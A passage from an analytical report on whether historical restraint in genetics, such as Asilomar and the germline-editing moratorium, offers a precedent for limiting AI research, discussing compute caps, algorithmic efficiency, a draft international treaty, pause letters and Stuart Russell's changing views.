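Berry draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. He argues that if editing has little medical use, its real use is enhancement, and most people in that Berkeley audience wanted a smarter baby. That market could be enormous. But intelligence depends on many genes as well as on upbringing, and experts doubt that editing could raise it much. So in 2019, the "huge potential" that Russell says people gave up consisted of a small medical use and a large use in enhancement that nobody knew how to deliver.

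Benjamin Hurlbut, one of Asilomar's critics, gives the law more credit. He told Undark that the US rider has "held a line" and given people time to discuss whether the halt should be temporary or permanent. The companies' behavior supports his view. If the rider made no difference, Manhattan Genomics would not have argued for changing it, and Preventive would have had less reason to look at the Emirates.

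But the rider can't explain why nobody is known to have made a gene-edited baby in the countries that never prohibited it. The risk of harming a child, the small number of patients and the memory of He's prison sentence may all have held people back there. It seems most likely that danger and low demand were the main restraints until about 2024, and that the law was a secondary barrier few people tested. Now that the tools are improving and investors are interested, restraint depends more on the law. Russell's example is still a real case of restraint, but it is weaker evidence that people will give up something they badly want.

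### What would count as failure?

Another secret birth would not by itself show that the ban had failed. If the authorities found and punished the people responsible, as China did, they would have enforced the ban after it was broken. Laboratory research like Egli's does not show that the ban has failed either, because the 2015 and 2019 statements allowed it.

Legalization is a harder case, because if a country approved editing for a few couples after meeting the conditions set by the 2015 summit, the moratorium would have ended as intended. One condition was that society agree, but nobody has said how to tell when it does. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, majorities in all 20 countries favored gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, yet majorities in 16 of them called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A government could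 cite the first answer as public support and ignore the second.

The ban would fail most clearly if a clinic in a country with no rules openly sold edited pregnancies to parents from countries that forbid them, and no one faced consequences. Something close to this has already happened with "three-person IVF", a related technique that is prohibited in the United States. It combines the parents' DNA with a small amount from a donor's egg, which daughters can pass on to their own children. In a November 2026 article for the Center for Genetics and Society, Emma McDonald Kennedy describes an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer the technique to foreign patients.

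## Does the comparison carry over to AI?

On page 156 of *Human Compatible*, Russell lists what makes germline editing easier to police than AI, and he never claimed that genetics was a close match. Some of his reasons are weaker now. In 2019 he described AI progress as happening mainly on whiteboards, but the strongest models of 2026 are trained in data centers, the largest of which use almost as much power as a million American homes.

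### Russell's own list

Germline editing is one identifiable procedure. Whether AI still differs in this respect depends on what a ban would cover. The difference has mostly disappeared for training the largest models, because a run in which thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers for weeks has a start and an end and uses a lot of electricity. The difference remains for the research behind those models, since an idea for training models more cheaply has none of these features and may fit on one page.

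Russell also says that germline editing needs special equipment, but frontier AI now needs it too. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data center, in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. A site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Frontier AI is now arguably harder to hide than germline editing, because He Jiankui could keep his embryo editing secret until after the twins were born, while nobody could hide the Memphis site for long. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that this could change if training stops needing many thousands of advanced chips.

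Training an AI model doesn't require patients, so hospital review boards like the one that turned down Martin Cline have no authority over it.

Russell's point that germline editing is a single application of a much wider science also holds. AI is a general-purpose technology, and critics of historical comparisons often raise this. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual objections are that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, involves many private developers, and changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because we learn something by finding out why a policy would not transfer. Russell uses germline editing in roughly this way.

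Finally, reproductive medicine already had regulators, but AI in 2019 had hardly any. By late 2026 the US government had shown that it could take a finished model off the market. However, while the FDA must allow a drug trial before it starts, no American agency has to approve a training run in advance.

### Money, numbers and rivals

Critics add three differences that Russell's list leaves out, though he discusses money in chapter 5. The biologists who held back had little to sell, whereas AI companies would lose sales if they stopped. Armies also want the technology. Finally, the cost of training frontier models has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and the investors who pay for it expect a return.

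The field is also bigger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced research. That is a small profession, but it has too many people to meet in one room, as the biologists did at Asilomar, and no single body funds them as NIH funded the biologists.

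Rivalry between states is probably the hardest difference to overcome. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about everyone else, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop its safety rules to win this race. He thinks the belief is wrong on its own terms because leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is a good argument against deregulating to get ahead, but it also suggests that a country that stopped on its own would soon lose its lead.

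None of these differences makes restraint impossible, but the reasons it was easy for biologists in the 1970s don't apply to rival companies in rival countries.

### A limit on training compute

Russell wrote in 2019 that nobody had proposed a plausible regulation to curtail AI research. That remark is out of date. The usual proposal now is to limit training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

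Training compute is an attractive thing to limit because outsiders can estimate it. It is roughly the number of chips, times their speed, times how long they run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them running at full speed for a week perform about 10²² FLOP. An inspector who knows how many chips a building holds and how long they have been running can work out the largest model anyone could have trained there. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a stand-in.

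Their draft, from November 2025, is the most detailed version of the idea. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Katja Grace's study of Asilomar. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits on new training runs:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model at all. This is slightly less than DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took to train (3 × 10²⁴).
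- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must hand over their code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors on the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train anything without asking.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. Anyone with more than sixteen H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, so small owners could not break the limit quickly. A large data center like the one in Memphis could in theory reach it in about eleven minutes, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

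The draft covers research as well as chips. Article VIII restricts work on making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. A technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. In this report's terms, the halt is a moratorium because it would end once the field had a good record of solving safety problems. The authors expect that this could take decades.

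Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. But nobody can promise that in advance because, as Russell noted in chapter 5, such work often produces general techniques.

Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily agree to prohibit research, and they correctly name toxin genes and highly dangerous pathogens as subjects that the 1975 rules put off limits. They claim only that precedents show people can set up such a scheme, not that it will work. Still, Asilomar is a weak precedent for their scheme, because the biologists' pause was brief and covered few experiments, and nobody inspected it. The draft's better precedents concern secrecy and weapons, such as the 1946 US law that made information about atomic weapons secret by default.

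The proposal is largely "plausible" as engineering but not yet as politics, since the authors admit that no government has the will to adopt it. Russell could still fairly say today that nobody has enacted a regulation to curtail AI research, though someone has now described one.

### What a fixed cap permits after two years

The main objection to a compute limit is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP took effect today, and the compute needed for any given ability fell by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a legal training run could produce abilities that take 10²⁴ × *gᵗ* FLOP with today's methods.

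Estimates of *g* vary widely. Scher and colleagues use 3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of about 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, also counts the training that comes after a model's first pass through its data. Its best estimate is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

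| Yearly gain | Where it comes from | What a run at the cap matches after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 50× | Top of Epoch AI's range | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

If training became 10× more efficient each year, a legal run in two years would match one that uses a hundred times the cap today. Worse, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, at the edge of the ban, would take only 10²², which sixteen unmonitored chips could do in a week. Even at 3× a year, a legal run in two years would beat DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

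The coalition could lower the cap every year, but it would then also have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues accept that this monitoring would eventually reach ordinary home computers, which they don't think anyone should monitor. That is why they would restrict research too. So over a few years, the compute limit depends on solving the problem of controlling research.

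The numbers in the table may be too pessimistic, because they come from a period when nobody was limiting compute. Some improvements help mainly in very large runs. In the small models tested for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), all the innovations together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of eight, compared with an estimated factor of 22,000 for the field over about a decade. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the biggest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A cap on compute would probably slow such advances.

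There are also reasons to worry in the other direction. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the gain higher still for developers catching up to a level others have already reached. They can learn from earlier work, and under a cap they could still learn from the strong models that already exist. Progress may also have sped up since Epoch AI made its guess. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A skeptic on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this was two years of delayed research and scaling arriving at once. If so, the pace may not last.

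### Who has actually held back?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark runs, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not ask them to stop releasing finished models. Russell signed the letter. A footnote listed human cloning, human germline modification, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics as technologies that society had already paused. The list included Russell's second precedent, the pause on germline modification, which has lasted. It did not include the 1974 moratorium, which looks much more like the pause the letter requested.

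More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, but no leading lab paused. One difference from 1974 is that the signers then included Boyer and Cohen, the pioneers of gene splicing, who were asking for a halt to their own work. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter.

The letter also drew responses from people who hold the objection that Russell answers. Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, wrote that there was no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in, and that it would be terrible policy if they did. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was happy for governments to regulate products but saw no point in regulating research and development. Ng's claim is about AI in particular, and LeCun's is about whether control is desirable. Neither says that research is uncontrollable in every field, so the example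 of the biologists does not refute them.

A different group of critics, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, replied that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for present harms. The first criticism is less convincing now that models are solving open problems in mathematics, but the letter could still have drawn attention away from those companies even if it didn't exaggerate.

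In 2026 companies and governments both tried some restraint, with mixed results. In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety criticized it for this in November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Competition should make it especially hard to keep a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do, so this is some evidence that AI research cannot be controlled.

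On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the new arrangements as licensing in practice. The withdrawal shows that governments can exert some control over AI companies, but it restricted the release of existing models and did not stop anyone from training new ones.

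OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 comes closer to restricting research itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs agree on common limits and not cross each one until they are good enough at monitoring their models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for such limits on November 30. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If other labs joined in, this would be the closest AI has come to the 1974 moratorium, because the people doing the work would be agreeing to wait until a condition was met.

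Pachocki uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A limit on perplexity deals with the efficiency problem because it applies whether a model improves through better algorithms or more chips. But Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 score almost the same on text prediction, but o1 scores far higher on Anthropic's index of abilities (142.5 against 127). Labs that had reached the limit could focus on reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

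Compliance would also be hard to check. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that each lab measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable, and that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier. Inspectors can count chips from outside, but they need the lab to show them a perplexity score.

### Asilomar as a warning and as a model

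In all these cases, companies proposed rules for themselves. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, think Asilomar has encouraged this habit. They mainly criticize 23 voluntary principles for AI that the Future of Life Institute drew up in 2017 at a conference on the same site in California. They find the principles vague and object that the people who stood to profit from AI were setting the terms on which everyone else would discuss it.

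The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference were mostly publicly funded scientists talking about laboratory hazards they understood. Paul Berg, one of the organizers, did not think the model would work in a field dominated by corporate scientists. By that point, he wrote in 2008, "it will simply be too late". Blue and Hogan also describe a reunion at Asilomar in 2000, attended by many of the original organizers, where participants agreed that the old approach no longer suited genetics, partly because of commercial interests. If they were right, the approach suits AI in 2026 even less.

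However, this is a criticism of self-regulation, and it doesn't support the claim that research is beyond control. Blue and Hogan want stronger legal powers to halt harmful uses of AI, which would take the decision away from developers.

Other writers draw a more optimistic lesson from the same history. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* cites the 1975 guidelines as evidence that oversight and innovation can go together. Abiri similarly argues that well-designed rules for AI would often help the industry, although much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation. Recombinant DNA research did thrive, but under rules that kept getting looser, so we can infer little from it about a field where the evidence of danger is growing.

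### Where Russell stands now

In 2019, Russell had no regulation to recommend, but six months after signing the pause letter, he wanted governments to step in at once. He told a London audience that the technology industry had held back regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens" (Fortune, 2023).

The next year Russell co-wrote a more specific proposal. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* with Russell as the last of five authors, argues that nobody can safely test a sufficiently capable AI agent that plans over long periods. It proposes forbidding developers to build such agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to make them. This resembles Russell's 2018 idea of asking developers to build only systems that answer questions, but it calls for a legal prohibition instead of a request.

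In October 2025 Russell also signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. In a comment published with the statement, he called this a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. But the prohibition would end when its conditions are met, which makes it a moratorium like the one of 1974 rather than a ban.

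It is therefore harder for Russell to use his opening reply from 2019, that people who hear a warning about risk wrongly imagine a plan to stop their research. Most AI researchers could continue under the measures he supports, but those trying to build superintelligence could not, and they would be right to think that he wants to stop them for now.
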